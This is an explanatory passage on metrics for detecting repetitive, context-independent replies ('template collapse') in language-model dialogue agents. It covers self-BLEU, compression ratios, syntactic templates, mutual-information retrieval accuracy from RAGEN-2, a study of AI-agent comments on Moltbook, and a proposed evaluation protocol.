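The replies "I understand. Thank you for letting me know!" and "I understand. Thank you for telling me that!" share 6 of their 8 words, 4 of their 7 word pairs, 3 of their 6 three-word sequences and 2 of their 5 four-word sequences. BLEU takes the geometric mean of these fractions, which is 0.54. "Okay, no problem. I appreciate you telling me" means much the same, but it shares no word pair with the first reply, so its BLEU score is zero.

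In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, Shaib and colleagues (2024) compared several such measures on news summaries written by people and by six language models. Self-BLEU depended little on text length, an advantage over distinct-n. However, it is slow because it compares every pair of replies, and a thousand replies make nearly half a million pairs. They estimated that pairwise measures would take 48 to 800 hours for about 50,000 short texts.

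Compression is much faster. A program such as gzip shrinks a file by replacing repeated strings with short references to an earlier copy, so repetitive text shrinks more:

compression ratio = original size / compressed size

If 10,000 bytes of replies compress to 4,000, the compression ratio is 2.5. If they compress to 2,000, the ratio is 5, which indicates more repetition. Some papers invert the scale. In *SPA* (2026), which measures the variety of rewritten articles, lower values indicate more repetition.

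Shaib and colleagues found that the compression ratio captures most of what the slower word-based scores do. But gzip can refer back only about 32,000 bytes, or roughly eight dialogues if an agent says 750 words in each. If a stock phrase appears only once in every twenty dialogues, gzip will miss the repetition.

The ratio also depends on length. In the news study, StableLM wrote the longest summaries and had the highest ratio, 2.72 compared with 2.54 for Llama-2. When Shaib and colleagues cut every summary to the length of the shortest one for the same article, StableLM's ratio fell to 2.39 and Llama-2's rose to 2.96, making Llama-2 the more repetitive of the two.

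Cutting texts to equal length is risky in dialogue because it removes the end of each text, where an agent's stock goodbyes would be. *SPA* also discards any text shorter than 100 words, which in a dialogue study would exclude every reply that just says "I understand". A developer can avoid both problems by joining each agent's replies from many dialogues and comparing, say, 10,000 words from each.

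#### Repeated sentence patterns

Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, define a template as a sequence of part-of-speech labels that recurs at least a set number of times in a collection of texts. They use a standard program to label each word, then look for sequences of four to eight labels. For example, "I understand your worry about the recital" and "We appreciate your interest in the chair" share only two words, but both consist of a pronoun, a verb, a possessive, a noun, a preposition, an article and a noun, in that order.

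How a developer counts these templates affects how different two collections of text appear. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) compares two collections of stories written by language models. In the older one, TinyStories, 59% of the stories contain "once upon a time". In SimpleStories, the most common four-word phrase is "took a deep breath", which appears in 7.5%. But when the researchers treated the 100 most common six-label sequences in each collection as templates, they found at least one in 100% of the TinyStories texts and 88.9% of the SimpleStories texts. The number of templates per token separated the collections more clearly, at 0.026 for TinyStories and 0.016 for SimpleStories.

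Even a varied collection has 100 most common sequences, and many of them come from ordinary grammar. A fairer test would pool an agent's replies from before and after training, find the most common sequences in the pool, and compare how often each version of the agent uses them.

Developers can also compress the grammatical labels instead of the words. Shaib and colleagues found more differences between people and models on this measure than on any other. With length held equal, the human texts had compression ratios of 5.18 to 5.25, and the texts from the six models had ratios of 5.38 to 5.63. Shaib and colleagues recommend routinely reporting this ratio with the ordinary compression ratio, self-BLEU and a count of long phrases that recur in different texts.

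### Similarity in meaning

A paraphrase can differ from the original in both words and grammar. To detect one, a program can convert each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculate how similar two lists are. The result is close to 1 for replies that mean nearly the same thing.

The diversity score in *SOTOPIA-Ω* works this way. It compares every pair of contributions by one agent in one dialogue:

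diversity = (average over all pairs of [1 − similarity¹⁰])¹⁰

The inner tenth power reduces a similarity of 0.9 to 0.35 but one of 0.99 only to 0.90, so by itself it would penalise mainly near-copies. The outer tenth power makes the score much stricter. The table shows the score when all of an agent's pairs are equally similar, multiplied by 100 as in the paper's results.

| Similarity of every pair | After the inner power | Diversity score |
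|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.01 | 94 |
| 0.7 | 0.03 | 75 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 32 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0 |

The score therefore exaggerates differences in the middle of the range. GPT-4 scored 91 and the untrained Mistral-7B scored 17. If every pair were equally similar, these scores would correspond to average similarities of about 0.62 and 0.83.

The score also depends on the number of turns. Suppose two of an agent's turns have a similarity of 0.9 and every other pair has 0.5. If the agent takes three turns, its score is 29. If it takes ten, there are 45 pairs instead of 3, and its score is 92. An agent that starts leaving conversations early could appear more repetitive just because it takes fewer turns.

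A developer could apply the same idea across dialogues by comparing what an agent says to different partners at the same point in the same scenario. The raw similarities might be easier to interpret than the score, but they also need a baseline, because two good replies about sharing a blanket will resemble each other anyway. In the news study, a related measure of similarity in meaning ranged only from 0.67 to 0.70 across human and model sources.

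### Whether the reply depends on the context

Distinct-n and self-BLEU, when computed on pooled replies, can miss whether an agent adapts its replies to its partner. Suppose an agent has four stock replies and talks to busy and annoyed partners equally often. It might use all four equally with both, or use two equally with busy partners and the other two equally with annoyed ones. Both versions produce the same replies in the same proportions, so their scores are identical.

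Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, separate the two cases with a standard identity from information theory:

H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X)

Here X is the context and Z is the text the model produces. H(Z) is the total variety of the text, and H(Z|X) is its variety for a fixed context. I(X;Z) is the mutual information, which measures how much can be inferred about the context from the text.

All three quantities are in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. An agent that chooses equally among four replies has a total variety of 2 bits. If it uses all four equally often in both contexts, H(Z|X) is also 2 bits and the mutual information is 0. If it reserves two for each context, only two choices remain once the context is known, so H(Z|X) is 1 bit and the mutual information is 1 bit.

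The two quantities can be high or low independently, which gives four combinations. The last column shows what each combination looks like when Maya asks several colleagues to swap shifts.

| Variety within a context | Dependence on context | Name in *RAGEN-2* | What Maya's agent might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Diverse reasoning | Think of several offers that suit each colleague |
| High | Low | Template collapse | Thank everyone in many different ways and never mention their reasons |
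| Low | High | Compressed reasoning | Make one fixed offer to each colleague, suited to that person |
| Low | Low | Low-entropy collapse | Say "I understand" to everyone |

Researchers who track only entropy during training usually measure the first column, so they could mistake template collapse for healthy variety. They could also be alarmed by compressed reasoning, which may be good behaviour in a negotiation.

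Wang, Gui and colleagues prove that if a model draws a fraction α of its outputs from a source that ignores the context, such as a set of stock replies, its mutual information falls to at most (1 − α) times its original value. If the agent with reserved replies began saying "I see" to everyone 40% of the time, its mutual information would fall from 1 bit to 0.6 bits.

#### How to estimate it

Wang, Gui and colleagues estimate mutual information from a batch of examples, because no one can list every text a language model might write. They take several contexts, have the model write several texts for each, and calculate how likely the model would have been to write each text in each context. A text that depends on its context should be much more likely in that context than in the others.

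Their simplest measure is retrieval accuracy, the share of texts that are more probable given their true context than given any other context in the batch. If the model has collapsed completely, accuracy falls to chance, which is about 1.6% for a batch of 64 contexts. If 40% of an agent's replies in a batch of ten contexts are completely generic and the rest clearly identify their context, the expected accuracy is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 64%.

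The other main measure compares probabilities:

estimate = average of [log p(z|x) − log p̄(z)]

where p(z|x) is the probability of the text in its own context and p̄(z) is its average probability over all contexts in the batch. In the example with reserved replies, these are 0.5 and 0.25, and the base-2 logarithm of their ratio gives the correct answer of 1 bit.

The estimate's upper limit depends on the number of contexts in the batch. With eight contexts, the limit is 3 bits per text, however specific the texts are. Wang, Gui and colleagues usually also divide by the number of tokens, so a 10-token text that identifies its context perfectly scores at most 0.3 bits per token, and a 100-token text at most 0.03. An agent that became wordier could therefore appear to depend less on its context. They also list a version that doesn't divide by length, which would be safer for comparing agents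 whose replies differ in length.

#### What the measure showed

Wang, Gui and colleagues trained small language models on puzzles, mathematics, web shopping, search and programming, and measured the reasoning the models wrote before acting. When the models were trained without a filter, retrieval accuracy fell before task success did, while entropy stayed high. A drop in retrieval accuracy may therefore be an early warning.

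Across runs with different training settings, the best version of the estimate had a rank correlation of 0.39 with task success, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly. Entropy's correlations were between −0.11 and −0.14. The estimate's correlation is useful but far from decisive, and some runs contradict it. One Sokoban run had a retrieval accuracy of 0.91 but solved only 16% of its puzzles at best and later collapsed. Another had an accuracy of 0.36 and solved 45%, more than any other run in that comparison.

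The researchers also found that reasoning got shorter in all eight settings they examined, and they describe this as a behavioural sign of template collapse. But one of the eight was a Sokoban run that used their remedy, which generally preserved the link between reasoning and context. Shorter reasoning therefore isn't enough to identify template collapse, even in the work that defines it.

#### The proposed filter

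Wang, Gui and colleagues attribute template collapse to contexts where rewards barely differ, so that the KL penalty and the entropy bonus dominate training. They prove that the size of the reward's contribution to an update is at most proportional to the standard deviation of the rewards.

One remedy, SNR-Aware (signal-to-noise ratio) Filtering, ranks the contexts in each batch by reward variance and keeps the smallest set that accounts for a chosen share of the total variance, usually 90%. If eight contexts have variances of 5, 4, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, the first two add up to 9 out of 10, so training uses only those two. The earlier StarPO-S filter, from *RAGEN*, instead kept a fixed proportion of the tasks.

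With PPO, the new filter raised the best success rate from 12.9% to 28.9% on Sokoban and from 67.0% to 77.9% on Frozen Lake. With GRPO, it raised the rate by 9 points on Sokoban but lowered it by 3 on Frozen Lake. The advantage also disappeared when the researchers made 80% or more of the environment's moves random, because high variance then mostly reflected luck.

To test the explanation, the researchers divided the Sokoban contexts into four groups by reward variance and trained a separate model on each. Retrieval accuracy fell steadily from 0.95 for the group with the highest variance to 0.73 for the group with the lowest. The success rate fell from 21.1% to 11.0%, although it was nearly equal for the two groups with the lowest variance. This is better evidence than the correlations because they controlled which contexts each model learned from.

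### Applying the test to dialogue

All of these experiments involve one agent working alone, and Wang, Gui and colleagues leave open how template collapse would behave when agents interact. The same mathematics applies if X is a scenario plus the conversation so far and Z is the agent's next utterance, but no one has tested whether the estimate would predict success in conversations.

One difficulty is that a reply can be easy to match to its context without being useful. "So you can't work Saturday because of your daughter's recital. I understand" would be easy to match to Daniel's message, but it doesn't help him. When Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4 with people, it tended to restate its partner's words in this way. "Thanks, Daniel!" would also be easy to match if nobody else in the batch were called Daniel.

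A developer can replace names with neutral labels and run the test again after deleting phrases copied from the partner. A reply about a shift is easy to tell from a reply about a chair, so a stricter test would use several versions of one scenario. For example, a good agent should respond differently when Daniel has a recital, when he has hurt his back, and when he has promised the day to his brother.

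Some generic replies are appropriate. "You're welcome" suits almost any expression of thanks, so even an excellent agent won't reach 100% accuracy. The accuracy measured on human replies to the same messages would be a more realistic target.

The probabilities can come from the agent itself or from a separate model. Using the same separate model for all agents makes the comparison fairer, but the estimates also depend on how well that model predicts dialogue.

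#### Varied comments that ignore the post

*Interaction Theater* (Shekkizhar and Earle, 2026) shows why variety and relevance need separate measures. This observational study uses about 800,000 posts and 3.5 million comments from three weeks in early 2026 on Moltbook, a social network where all the participants are AI agents.

One study measured the variety of each agent's comments by compressing pairs of them, separately and together. If two comments compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately and 210 bytes together, the distance between them is (210 − 100)/120 = 0.92. If they were near-copies and compressed to 125 bytes together, the distance would be only 0.21. Among agents with at least ten comments, 67.5% had an average distance of 0.8 or more, meaning their comments were largely independent of one another. Only 3.6% had an average below 0.5.

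To measure relevance, Shekkizhar and Earle compared how many content words a comment shared with its own post and with ten random posts. In a sample of about 50,000 comments, 65% shared no more with their own post than with the random ones. The agents varied what they said, but most of their comments could have appeared under almost any post.

The 67.5% figure depends on compression distance, which Shekkizhar and Earle themselves call unreliable for short texts, and the median comment had just 22 tokens. Word overlap can also miss a relevant comment that uses different vocabulary. Of the 56% of comments that shared no content words with their post, 29% were related to it in meaning. That leaves about 40% of the whole sample with neither shared content words nor a related meaning.

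Replies to other comments did better, with 27% sharing no content words with the comment they answered. Dialogue is more like these exchanges than like comments under a post, so the overall figures probably overstate the problem for dialogue agents. Nobody knows which models or instructions the Moltbook agents used, and some were evidently there to advertise. The study therefore can't show whether reinforcement learning contributed to their generic comments.

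The method is still useful because it needs only the text. A developer without access to a model's probabilities can check whether each reply is closer to its own conversation than to ten other conversations.

### A test protocol

No single measure covers every way that an agent's replies can become templated, so a test for collapse needs several. It should compare the trained agent with the version from before reinforcement learning, using the same sampling settings for both. If the budget allows, the developer should repeat the training a few times, because one run may collapse by chance.

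The developer could choose partners as *SOTOPIA-Ω* did. It used GPT-3.5 as a fixed partner, chose at random who spoke first, and also tested each agent with a copy of itself.

Full dialogues provide the turn and word counts, the breakdowns needed to interpret them, and the similarity among an agent's utterances within each dialogue. Comparing replies across contexts requires the two versions of the agent to answer identical messages, but their conversations will soon diverge. One solution is to stop about 50 existing dialogues partway through and have each version write eight possible next replies to every one.

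The differences among the eight replies to one message measure variety within a context, and the matching test uses the same replies to measure how much they depend on the context. With 50 contexts, random guessing would be 2% accurate. If accuracy fell from 80% to 60%, the standard error of the difference would be about 9 points, treating each context as a single observation. That 20-point drop would be hard to attribute to chance, but detecting a 10-point drop would require more contexts.

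Different problems should produce different patterns.

| What the trained agent does | Turns | Words per utterance | Similarity within a dialogue | Matching accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a stock reply and leaves | Fall | Fall | Too few utterances to tell | Falls |
| Gives everyone the same long speech in stages | Steady or rise | Rise | Steady | Falls |
| Repeats one specific demand | Often rise | Steady | Rises | Steady |
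| Restates what the partner said | Steady | Steady or rise | Steady | Steady or rises |
| Makes the same good offers in fewer words | Steady | Fall | Steady | Steady |

People also need to read the replies, as the last two rows show. No automatic measure in the table would reveal that restating the partner's words is unhelpful, and the word count alone would make the improvement in the last row look like a problem.

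Asking people to rate diversity directly may not work well. Shaib and colleagues cite research in which people tended to confuse a text's diversity with its quality. A more concrete task is to show a reader one reply and four conversations, with names removed, and ask which conversation the reply belongs to. A reader who guessed at random would be right 25% of the time. Including replies from people would show how well readers can do when the speaker was paying attention to the conversation.

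Other readers can then compare pairs of complete dialogues from the same scenario, one from each version of the agent. They should judge which agent handled its partner better and whether either left too soon, without knowing which version is which. The developer can shuffle the order and remove labels but can't hide the length of the replies, so readers who prefer longer or shorter text may still favour one version. Comparing the verdicts for pairs whose replies are similar in length with those for the rest would give some idea of how much length affects the verdicts.
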